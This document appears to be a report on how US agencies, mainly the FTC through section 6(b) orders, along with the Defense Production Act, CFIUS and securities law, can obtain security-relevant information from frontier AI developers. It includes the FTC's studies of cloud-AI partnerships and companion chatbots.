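# How US regulators use general information powers on AI companies: the FTC, CFIUS and securities disclosure

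## What the government would need to know, and the powers it already has

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. No federal statute requires them, as AI developers, to tell the government what their models can do or how they protect them. But federal agencies have older powers to get information from companies of every kind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to answer questions and produce documents. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Securities law, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces, requires companies to disclose facts that matter to investors.

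These powers may produce information that helps a government judge the security risks of advanced AI, although Congress did not design any of them to monitor AI development. Two of them became more important in autumn 2026, when the FTC sent demands about AI safety incidents and Anthropic became a listed company. How useful the powers are depends on what a government needs to know.

### What only the developer knows

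Once a company releases a model, academics, rival firms and government testers can study it by putting questions to it. Before release, or if the model is never released, only the developer and those it gives access can do so. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the dangers that make this limited access a concern for governments: future models might help terrorist groups or hostile states acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or attack critical infrastructure through its computers.

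Training is equally hard to see from outside, including whether an intruder or a disloyal employee could have tampered with it. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run it, and nobody can tell from a company's products how well it protects the weights. Developers also run their own tests for dangerous abilities and may publish only part of the results. When a model takes an action that nobody intended, or someone breaks into the company's systems, the developer may be the only party that knows.

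Security-relevant visibility means government knowledge of capabilities, training, protection of weights, test results and serious incidents. According to the Congressional Research Service brief *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), early access gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive and defensive cyber uses and may expose vulnerabilities sooner. The brief also warns that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

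### The reporting duty of 2023

For about a year the federal government had a mandatory reporting scheme for this kind of information. President Biden created it through Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023 and which appears as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.2 directed the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. In the Institute for Law & AI's summary, the companies had to report under three headings:

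- **Training:** how they developed and trained the models, and what security measures protected the integrity of the training.
- **Weights:** who owned and possessed the model weights, and what security measures protected them.
- **Red-team results:** how the models performed when testers deliberately tried to draw out dangerous behavior.

These headings are a convenient standard for assessing other powers, since they show what one administration thought it had to know. The duty required reports "on an ongoing basis" and began at the development stage, so a company could not escape it by keeping a model in-house. However, none of the headings mentions incidents. A company would have had to report a break-in or a misbehaving model only if it bore on training, weights or test results, so incident reporting needs separate attention.

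By January 29, 2024, Commerce had begun requiring reports, according to the department's social media posts, which mainly emphasized safety test results. When the Institute wrote its memo, Commerce had not published a proposed rule or any further details, so outsiders could not check how much the companies were handing over.

### How section 705 works

An executive order can instruct federal agencies, but it needs a statute to bind private companies. For section 4.2, that statute was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the President steer domestic industry for national defense. The order did not name a particular provision of the Act, but the Institute concluded from the order's wording and Commerce's later statements that it relied mainly on section 705.

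The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the President obtain information from any person by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise". He may require people to keep records and submit reports, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The demand must be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A standing order, Executive Order 13603, delegates the power to Commerce.

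The section requires the President to issue regulations with two safeguards. A competent authority must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts, and the government must confirm that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company refuses a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A court order or a prison term for an executive would matter to a frontier developer, but the fine is too small to matter.

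Section 705 also protects the information companies hand over. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the information unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. This protection is sensible for information about how a developer guards its model weights, because publishing those details would help thieves.

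Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbying groups doubted that section 705 could support the 2023 duty. They argued that the Act concerned production rather than restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute's author found these arguments legally dubious. The statutory text supports that judgment, because section 705 grants a power to gather information and does not require a declared emergency.

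A better objection is that a duty to report indefinitely departed from past practice. Commerce had mostly used the section for one-time surveys of defense-relevant industries, called "industrial base assessments". It finished one on supply chains for information and communications technology in February 2022, and its last survey of the AI sector dated from 1994. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans who own and work in those companies. His remark does not bind anyone, as the Institute noted, and nobody had tested the objection in court when the Institute wrote.

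### Where the Act stands now

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. This ended the instruction to Commerce but did not change section 705. A president could issue a similar instruction as long as the Act is in force.

That proviso matters because most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records a lapse from October to November 2025. The revived Act was due to expire on January 30, 2026, but in December 2025 Congress extended it to September 30. The latest extension, to December 11, 2026, is in section 2004 of a stopgap spending law printed in the Congressional Record (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the President signed that law in early September. The Act was therefore still in force on December 5, 2026, with six days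 left before it was due to expire.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a pending House bill for a longer renewal, which would extend the expiring provisions through September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

If the Act lapses again, it will be unclear whether section 705 still applies. Under the section's own wording, the power continues for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. But the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* lists the few provisions that survive expiry, and section 705 is not among them. A company that received a new demand during a lapse could at least argue that it did not have to comply.

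### Voluntary access in place of the duty

Federal policy has since relied mainly on cooperation. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to set up a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure companies. An earlier outline had suggested 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final order explicitly rules out licensing or preclearance.

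The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary review could fall short if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too brief to find the risks. A company that participates may be asked detailed questions about its model's architecture, training data and red-team results, and its answers would cover much of the first and third headings of the 2023 duty. Older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, access to major new models, but they do not include every frontier developer.

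Two other steps show how unsettled the policy is. A December 2025 order (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, but it imposed no duty on developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials can take that step only for models they know about.

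### Three bodies with other jobs

The FTC protects consumers and competition. Section 5 of its founding statute prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and when the agency suspects a violation it can issue a civil investigative demand (CID), a civil subpoena for documents, answers or testimony. It can also study an industry without suspecting a violation, using a section 6(b) order that requires a company to file a written report. The agency has extended its consumer mandate to security before. In a series of data security cases, it argued that companies owed their customers reasonable protection of personal data, and the Institute for Law & AI reports that the vast majority ended in settlements requiring better security practices and outside audits. That theory fits badly guarded model weights less well than badly guarded customer records, because the people a thief later harms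 may never have dealt with the company.

CFIUS, an interagency committee, has the purpose closest to the yardstick of the three because it protects national security, but it can ask for information only when there is a foreign investor. It can attach binding conditions to a transaction, known as a mitigation agreement, or recommend that the President block or unwind the deal. Before 2018 it could review only investments that might give a foreigner some control of a US business. Congress then extended its reach to some minority stakes, partly because a Pentagon report had warned that China was using such stakes in start-ups, including AI start-ups, to avoid the committee's review. By the Institute's count in 2024, presidents had blocked six transactions on the committee's recommendation since 2012. All six involved Chinese investors, and three of the targets made semiconductors or the equipment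 to produce them. The committee's powers are in the Defense Production Act too, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists them among the provisions that do not expire.

The SEC protects investors, and its rules apply when a company sells securities. Before offering shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, Form S-1, and once listed it must keep reporting. Much of what it has to disclose depends on materiality, which is whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. A private company can keep far more to itself, though it may not deceive the people who buy its shares. Unlike the information gathered under the other two powers, most securities disclosure is public. Foreign intelligence services can read it too, so a company has good reason to keep its security details vague.

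### How one group ranked the options in 2024

The Institute's memo took up a larger problem than information. It asked which existing powers could support a system for tracking and licensing AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their dissemination. Its short answer was that existing powers could not do the whole job. It then put eleven candidates in order of likely relevance. The first six were:

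| Rank | Authority | Use for tracking AI | Likelihood of use, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defense Production Act | Yes, through section 705 | Already in use; further use reasonably likely |
| 2 | Export controls | None listed; licensing only | Already in use for hardware; new uses likely |
| 3 | Emergency powers | Yes, such as reports by cloud providers on foreign customers | One statute in use; the other unlikely |
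| 4 | Conditions on federal funding | Yes, for companies that accept the conditions | Reasonably likely |
| 5 | FTC consumer protection powers | Yes, through industry studies | Somewhat likely for tracking; unlikely for licensing |
| 6 | CFIUS | Yes, mainly indirect | Unlikely to track or license frontier models directly |

These ranked above the Atomic Energy Act, copyright law, antitrust law, the statutes on biological and chemical weapons, and the program that controls dangerous pathogens. Securities law does not appear.

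The ranking places the FTC too low for anyone interested only in information. Export controls rank higher because they can restrict what companies do, and the memo does not list them as a tracking tool. The emergency power then in use was the basis for a proposed rule that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers training powerful models, so it would have revealed little about American developers' work on their own models. Funding conditions do not reach companies that take no federal money. A section 6(b) order can require American developers to report on their own models whether or not they take federal money.

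Parts of the memo are also out of date. The Institute ranked the Defense Production Act first partly because of Executive Order 14110, which was then still in force. It saw "little indication" that the FTC wanted broader responsibilities for AI safety, but the demands of autumn 2026 put that in doubt. It also cited commentators who thought the agency's consumer powers were an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development. That criticism has held up better because it is based on the FTC's statute rather than on what the agency wants to do.

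### A model that nobody outside has heard of

A hypothetical case shows where the powers differ. A frontier developer has trained a new model but has not released it. The model is very good at finding serious, exploitable flaws in widely used software. The company uses it only for its own engineering and research and has told no one, including the software's makers, its investors and government agencies. No customer has been harmed, and as far as the company knows, nobody has stolen the model's weights.

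Under the 2023 duty, the company would have had to report its training of the model, its possession of the weights and how it protected them, and the model's ability to find flaws if red-team tests had revealed it. The 30-day review in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and comes before a model's release to trusted partners. This company plans no release, so even if it were cooperative, it could use the model for a long time without triggering the review.

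The older powers depend on facts that have little to do with the model's capabilities. The FTC would need a reason to ask about a product that no consumer uses, or a study broad enough to include it. CFIUS would need a foreign investor. Under securities law, the company would have to be selling shares or already listed, and the model would have to matter to a reasonable investor. These facts could change while the model stays the same, for instance if a foreign sovereign wealth fund bought a stake or the company decided to go public. The flaws remain unfixed in the meantime, so it also matters how quickly an answer arrives and whether it reaches an agency that can get them fixed.

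## How the FTC can compel a company to file a report

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC make a company answer written questions about itself. The provision dates from 1914 and is codified at 15 U.S.C. § 46(b). It covers a company's "organization, business, conduct, practices, management" and its relations with other companies and individuals. The FTC may demand annual reports, special one-off reports or both. It decides the form of the answers and whether the company must give them under oath, and it must set a reasonable deadline.

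### Why the FTC needs no suspicion, and whom it cannot ask

The FTC needs "reason to believe" that someone is breaking or has broken the law before it can file a complaint, but not before it can order a report under section 6(b). In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) describes section 6(b) as a basis for wide-ranging studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. Section 6(f), under which the FTC reports to Congress and recommends new legislation, helps explain the difference. To do that job, the FTC has to be able to study companies that are obeying the law, because the law itself may need to change.

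The statute excludes banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers, including telephone companies. The FTC may study insurance only when a majority of the members of one of two congressional committees request it. The FTC can still require a report from a bank or a carrier if it needs the report to investigate another industry, so a study of AI developers could include a bank that finances their data centers.

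Nonprofits are harder to compel because the Act defines a corporation as a body organized to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members. A charity or university laboratory that trained a powerful model could therefore argue that it does not have to comply. A developer that sells access to its models would be unlikely to win that argument.

### From the vote to the sworn answer

A study starts when the commissioners adopt a resolution that authorizes compulsory process, the general term for legally binding demands for information. Staff then send each company an order. For example, the FTC sent its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) to companies that offer companion chatbots. The order relies on a resolution of September 10, 2025, whose title limits the inquiry to the companies' advertising, safety and data handling practices.

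The order contains 23 numbered "specifications", the FTC's word for its questions and document requests. Many begin with "Describe in Detail", which the order defines as providing a narrative that explains each material change, when it took effect and why the company made it. Companies also had to support many of their answers with documents, which the order defines broadly enough to include drafts, Slack messages and files on employees' own devices. Most questions applied to the period from January 1, 2022 until the day the company fully complied, so the answers had to cover events that happened while the company was writing them.

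Each company had 45 days from receiving the order to respond. Within the first 14 days, it had to tell FTC staff whether it held all the information the FTC wanted. If it did not, it had to list each question it could not fully answer and name whoever had the missing material. In the order, the FTC also told companies to arrange a meeting with staff as soon as possible and encouraged them to propose narrower versions of the questions.

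That negotiation can change what the government learns. The company's lawyers can check its records before proposing a narrower question, but FTC staff can't see those records when they consider the proposal. If a developer offered a summary of its red-team tests instead of the full results, the staff would need some technical knowledge to judge what they were giving up.

An official who prepared the report or supervised its preparation must swear to it. If an answer is incomplete, the company must give the information it has and explain what is missing and why. It must also hand over the documents it relied on to write the report. Under the U.S. Code's *Offenses and penalties*, anyone who willfully makes a false statement in a required report commits a crime, punishable by a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to three years in prison, or both. The fine is small, but the possible prison term gives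 the official who swears to the report a reason to check it.

Staff then analyze the answers, and the Commission decides what to publish. Section 6 sets no deadline for either. As an example of a finished study, the FTC cites its October 2016 report on "patent assertion entities", firms that make money by acquiring patents and enforcing them.

### Why most studies stop at nine companies

The Paperwork Reduction Act slows down any federal agency that wants to send orders to more than nine entities within 12 months. Ferguson (2025) described the procedure in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, shortly before he became the FTC's chairman. The agency must first publish its proposed questions and accept public comments for 60 days. It then reviews the comments and submits the questions to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, for approval. The FTC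 must also publish a second notice for comment in connection with that review, as its 2015 notice for a study of merger remedies shows.

OMB has 60 days to decide whether to approve the request, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). If it doesn't answer in time, the agency can require OMB to issue a control number valid for up to a year. An approval lasts at most three years. Without a valid control number, the agency may not collect the information and companies do not have to respond.

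Ferguson was writing about a proposed study of large landlords. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) estimated that about 32 investors would receive orders, so the FTC needed OMB clearance. Ferguson had been voting against new rules and policies since the November 2024 election, but he agreed to publish this notice because the next administration would control both remaining decisions: whether the FTC submitted the questions and whether OMB approved them.

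His reasoning applies equally to AI. A study of up to nine companies needs only the Commission's approval, but a larger one can go ahead only if the White House also consents or doesn't object in time. An administration that wanted to spare AI companies a broad inquiry could refuse clearance.

Clearance can, however, support annual reporting, which Section 6(b) expressly allows. The FTC (2024) had OMB's permission to order ten or more of the largest cigarette and smokeless tobacco manufacturers to report data such as their annual sales and marketing spending. A similar program for frontier developers would be the closest the FTC could come to the ongoing reporting duty of 2023, though it would need a new approval at least every three years.

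The definition reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Ten or More Persons* counts toward the ten any independent entity to which a recipient can reasonably be expected to forward the questions, and it specifically mentions separately incorporated subsidiaries and affiliates. This is probably why the chatbot order told companies not to seek information from such subsidiaries and affiliates, though they had to supply anything they already held or controlled. A developer that belongs to a larger corporate group could therefore leave gaps in its answers, even if it had to tell the FTC who held the missing records.

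Although there are few frontier developers, a request to all of them might still count as exceeding the limit of nine. The regulation behind that definition, 5 CFR 1320.3, presumes that a request to all or most of an industry involves ten or more persons. The FTC could reply that frontier developers are a small part of the AI industry, or try to rebut the presumption by counting them. But a company that wanted to delay the study could still argue that the presumption applies.

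### What happens if a company refuses

A company that objects can petition the FTC to limit or quash the order. If the agency follows the procedure it uses for subpoenas and CIDs, the full Commission, which issued the order, is also the first to rule on the petition.

If the company still does not file, the FTC can send it a notice of default. If the company has not filed 30 days later, a daily penalty begins. Congress set the penalty at $100, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $698, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). That figure took effect in January 2025 and did not rise in 2026 because OMB canceled that year's adjustments (FCC, 2026).

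At that rate, a full year of default would cost about $255,000, and the government would have to sue to collect it. Judge Kevin Thomas Duffy's *Memorandum & Order* concerns one such suit, against a company that failed to file a financial form the FTC had required in 1980. The government asked for $39,100, or 391 days at the old rate. A penalty of this size would not worry a frontier developer, though it might worry a small business.

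More seriously, the FTC can ask a federal district court to order the company to comply. Anyone who disobeys the order risks a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The FTC therefore needs a judge's support to compel a company that keeps refusing to file.

Judges start from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1950. The FTC had ordered salt producers not to fix prices, and it required them to file further reports on how they were complying. Two companies refused, arguing among other things that section 6(b) was meant for general economic surveys, not for checking on particular companies. The Court ruled for the government, holding that an agency's demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is "not too indefinite" and the information is "reasonably relevant". The justices compared the FTC to a grand jury, which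 can investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, and said that even "official curiosity" could be enough. They added that an inquiry might be so sweeping, and so unrelated to its proper subject, that it exceeded the agency's power.

An agency can easily pass this test. Questions about which models a developer has trained, what its tests found and how it protects the weights are definite, and they plainly concern its business and practices. A company's best argument against them would be that the FTC lacks authority, because Congress set it up to protect consumers and competition, and a study of, for example, foreign military uses of AI is another agency's job. The text of section 6(b) does not limit the subjects of a report in this way, but FTC lawyers would be wise to connect their questions to consumer harm.

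### The Media Matters case

Under *Morton Salt*, a company has little chance of defeating a demand by arguing that it is too broad. But in 2025 a nonprofit succeeded, at least for a time, by arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its speech. The case concerned a CID, but a company could raise the same constitutional objection to a 6(b) order.

In November 2023 Media Matters for America, which monitors the US media, reported that corporate advertisements on the social network X had appeared next to antisemitic posts and that X's owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. In May 2025 the FTC, which was looking into advertising boycotts, sent Media Matters a sixteen-page demand for material including its editorial methods, its budgets and its communications with other groups. The demand did not identify the violation under investigation, although the statute on CIDs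 requires this. Media Matters sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, Media Matters argued that the FTC was retaliating against it and that, as a nonprofit, it was outside the agency's jurisdiction. In August a district judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the demand on the basis of the retaliation argument.

The FTC asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to suspend her ruling while it appealed. On October 23, 2025, two of the three judges refused, in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. They first had to decide whether Media Matters could sue. Under a 1927 Supreme Court decision, a company that receives an FTC demand normally cannot challenge it until the agency goes to court to enforce it. The majority made an exception because the demand was already harming Media Matters.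 Other groups had stopped working with the organization, and its editors were holding back a story about the FTC.

To prove retaliation, Media Matters had to show that its speech was protected, that the FTC's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech caused the action. At this stage the FTC disputed only the last point. The majority found enough support for Sooknanan's finding of causation in the lawsuits and official demands Media Matters had faced since the article, and in officials' statements. Before becoming chairman, Ferguson had called for an investigation of advertiser boycotts, and he later hired senior staff who had publicly insulted the group. But the judges stressed that the facts were "presumably unique" and that Media Matters would face "daunting legal hurdles" before it could win outright.

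The appeals court heard argument on April 13, 2026, and three days later the FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters. The agency told the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's regularly updated page *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The court dismissed the appeal on May 4, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Media Matters then dropped its suit and announced that the FTC had agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. The October 2025 order is therefore the appeals court's last ruling on the substance, and no court reached a final decision on whether the FTC had retaliated.

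The law on when a recipient can sue may have moved further in recipients' favor. Dreid (2026) reported in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* that the Supreme Court had just ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy center. Media Matters said the decision supported its view that a court could block an FTC demand before the agency tried to enforce it.

A frontier developer that had publicly criticized an administration could try to challenge an FTC demand as retaliation, as Media Matters did. It would need evidence that officials were reacting to its speech. To get into court early, it would also need to show that the demand was already restricting what it said or whom it worked with, which is easier for a news organization than for a software company. The argument would be stronger against a CID aimed at one outspoken company than against a 6(b) study, because it is hard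 to show that questions are retaliatory when eight competitors have received the same ones.

### What the public gets to see

Section 6(f) lets the FTC publish the parts of its information that are in the public interest, except trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Until 1980, the statute protected only trade secrets and customer names and left the rest to the agency's judgment.

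In the chatbot order, the FTC promised to report confidential information only in aggregate or anonymous form. It also promised, with some exceptions, to give a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything the company had marked confidential. An FTC employee who makes information public without permission commits a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $5,000 or up to a year in prison. The agency can disclose much more when the facts are already public. In the proposed landlord study, it planned to publish lists of individual properties because states and counties already made the ownership records available.

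Aggregation suits an industry with many companies and comparable figures, such as rents or advertising budgets. It works badly for frontier AI because there are only a few developers and they test their models in different ways. A sentence about "one respondent" whose model had an unusual ability could identify the company, so the FTC would have to keep such findings vague or leave them out. That caution is useful for the security of model weights, but a published study may be much less informative than the answers behind it. FTC staff see those answers in full, and the law allows some confidential sharing with other agencies, under conditions that are very important for security.

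### Asking about the unreleased model

The hypothetical developer from the previous section has a model that is very good at finding exploitable flaws in software, uses it only internally and has told nobody about it. The FTC could ask about the model in a 6(b) order. The statute doesn't limit reports to products on sale, and the chatbot order covered products that a company "is developing or plans to deploy" in the United States. A company that had built the underlying model itself had to describe the training data and how it had trained, tested and red-teamed the model. It also had to describe the assessments of negative effects it made before deployment.

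Whether the company had to mention this model would depend on the wording of the order. Those questions all concerned "AI Companion" products, which the FTC defined broadly as programs that use generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for instance by giving professional advice. An engineering tool that answers employees' questions might fit the definition on a literal reading. The company's lawyers would argue that nobody would call it a companion, and the title of the resolution would support their argument. To get a clear answer, the FTC would have to ask about every model the company had trained above a certain size, whether or not it planned to release it, and for the results of any cyber capability tests.

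The FTC could ask that question without knowing that the model existed. But it would first have to decide to study frontier developers, and in this case nothing would prompt it to, because there are no consumer complaints, misleading advertisements or reported incidents. Section 6(b) does not require a company to report anything until the agency orders it to.

If the FTC followed the timetable of its chatbot order, a company's answers would arrive about six weeks after it received the questions. Before that, staff would need time to draft the questions and the commissioners would need time to approve them. The FTC could set a shorter deadline if it was reasonable, or grant extensions, which are likely when a company has to search years of internal messages. If the study went to ten or more companies and OMB used its full 60 days, the earliest answers would come about five and a half months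 after the FTC first published its questions. A company that fought the order in court could delay its answers for much longer, at a penalty of $698 a day.

Even six weeks is a long time to leave serious flaws unfixed in widely used software, especially if a model from another developer or a hostile government can find the same ones. The report would also cover only one point in time. If the company finished a more capable model a week after fully complying, the FTC would not hear about it unless it had ordered annual reports or sent new questions.

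## What the FTC asked about AI partnerships and companion chatbots

Before autumn 2026, the FTC had sent section 6(b) orders to frontier developers for two studies. The first, begun in January 2024, covered the deals through which Microsoft, Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic. The second, begun in September 2025, covered companion chatbots, which talk to people as a friend or confidant would. Neither study was about security, but a developer can hardly describe its closest business partner, or the tests it runs before releasing a chatbot, without revealing something about its models.

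### Five requests about three partnerships

Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the data centers where developers train and run AI models, a business called cloud computing. They also build their own models. By January 2025 Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the FTC staff report on the study, gives these figures. FTC technology staff put the total at "more than $20 billion" in a blog post about the report.

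The public knew the sums but not most of the terms. In January 2024 the commissioners voted to send orders to the five companies, few enough to avoid the White House clearance that a study of ten or more would have needed. Staff kept the orders short because the deals were changing quickly. They made five requests:

1. The agreements themselves, including side letters, and every strategic reason for the deal that the company's officers, directors or employees had discussed.
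2. How far the partners influenced each other's decisions, for instance on product launches, prices and hiring, with the subjects, dates and participants of regular meetings and any board seats or oversight rights.
3. Every analysis of the deal's likely effects that anyone had prepared for senior management.
4. Senior management's documents since January 1, 2022 on exclusivity, privileged access to a partner's products, restrictions on a partner's decisions, and competition in cloud computing and generative AI.
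5. Everything the company had given to any other government body, American or foreign, in an inquiry into these subjects.

The last request asked the companies for whatever they had given foreign regulators, so the FTC could read that material without negotiating with a foreign government. Britain's competition authority had invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, and the European Commission announced in January 2024 that it was looking into agreements of this kind. The FTC could use similar wording to find out what a developer had told another country about its safety tests.

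### What the investors received

The companies submitted material until September 2024, and the FTC released the staff report on January 17, 2025. Staff found that the cloud companies had gained significant equity in their partners and, in more than one deal, a share of revenue. Amazon and Google reportedly held nonvoting shares in Anthropic, and OpenAI would reportedly pay Microsoft at most $92 billion in profits. Some of the companies recognized that a cloud company might one day buy its partner outright, though others were less receptive to the idea.

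An investor without voting rights can still influence a developer. At least one deal let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company a right to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. More than one deal restricted what the developer could do with other cloud providers. At least one required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model itself before offering it there.

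The developers also promised to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services, an arrangement staff called "circular spending". Press reports put Anthropic's commitments at at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google, and OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft at "billions". At least one cloud company had said publicly that such commitments were separate from the investments and handled by different teams. The internal documents suggested that more than one company saw them as linked. One cloud company listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a deal.

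That list, which staff could not have found in a newspaper, is the report's best evidence for the value of compulsory orders, because it let the FTC compare a company's announcements with its managers' messages to each other. The FTC could also use compulsory orders to check a developer's public claims about its security.

Staff also described how hard it can be for a developer to leave its cloud provider. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. Staff treated this difficulty as a problem for competition, but it would also hinder a developer that lost confidence in its provider's security and wanted to move its models out quickly.

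### Who already had access to the models

A government that wants to know how someone might steal a model's weights first needs to know who already has access to them, and the study produced a good deal of information on that. Staff found that more than one deal gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technologies, a category that includes models, training methods and source code. In certain cases the cloud company could test these technologies or sell products based on them. Staff also quoted a 2023 interview in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work alone.

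Under at least one deal, employees of one partner also joined teams at the other and spent most of their time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. At least one cloud company had access to the text or other output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. Such training can transfer some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. The partners also worked together on AI chip design. One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs.

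In section 5.3 of the report, staff raised the concern that a cloud company could use this knowledge to improve models that compete with its partner's. One company's internal document mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. The cloud companies also run marketplaces that offer models from many developers, and they can see which models customers use there. That gives them information even about developers in which they have no stake.

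The same facts also raise concerns about theft and sabotage. Each engineer working inside a partner company is another person who could leak information, and each shared model may be another copy to protect. When FTC staff wrote the report, OpenAI and Anthropic had used only cloud companies for large-scale computing, so their model weights presumably sat on machines that neither developer owned. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to attack the partner than the developer.

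Staff did not discuss these risks. They cited an Anthropic post titled *Frontier Model Security*, but only in a footnote to the statement that models are valuable intellectual property. In their blog post, they proposed six sets of questions for future research. The set closest to security is about how a cloud company shares information among its AI, investment and cloud teams, and the concern is again commercial advantage.

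The unpublished answers may be more useful. The companies had to hand over their contracts and name the people who took part in regular meetings. The contracts should show who was entitled to use the models and on what terms. A security official could probably work out from these documents which companies held copies of the weights, information that the 2023 reporting duty had required.

### What the redactions hide

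Readers of the published report can learn much less. Staff combined or anonymized confidential answers and redacted parts of the passages they quoted, including the names of the companies, the size of some discounts on computing and, in places, the substance of the passage. For example, staff wrote that some companies thought a cloud company might buy its partner, but redacted the words they quoted from one company's internal documents on the subject.

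Staff also repeatedly wrote "at least one partnership" without saying which, though the study covered only three partnerships and two developers. A reader learns that a cloud company planned to train its models on its partner's output, but not whether that partner was OpenAI or Anthropic. An official at another agency who has only the published version can't follow up on such facts without asking the FTC which company they concern.

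### Two commissioners object to section 5

Commissioner Ferguson voted to publish the report. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he wrote that some of its contents were already public, but that the companies' documents added valuable insights. He thought AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, so he wanted the FTC to avoid rushing into regulation while making sure that those companies did not gain control of the AI developers.

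He dissented from section 5, in which staff discussed what the partnerships might lead to. He argued that a study of three deals, completed in less than a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even the deals themselves. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

This criticism is fair on competition, and staff had conceded much of it by writing that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope. It does not weaken the findings about access to the developers' technology. Most of those facts are in section 4, which Ferguson did not criticize, and they matter for security whether or not the predictions in section 5 come true.

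Holyoak (2025) also dissented from section 5 in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She thought the report valuable because it described a few important partnerships in more detail than any earlier publication had. She suggested that future work examine whether contracts between such companies include terms meant to change consumer products in ways that restrict free speech.

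Neither commissioner mentioned the security of the technology the partners were sharing. Ferguson did raise national interests, but he worried that regulation might push AI development into hostile countries. The statute would have let the commissioners ask about security, so its absence from the study reflects their and their staff's interests at the time.

### Seven companies with chatbots

Ferguson became chairman soon afterwards, and in September 2025 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to issue the second set of orders. According to the FTC's announcement, the recipients were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Instagram belongs to Meta but received its own order, probably because the FTC had told recipients not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries.

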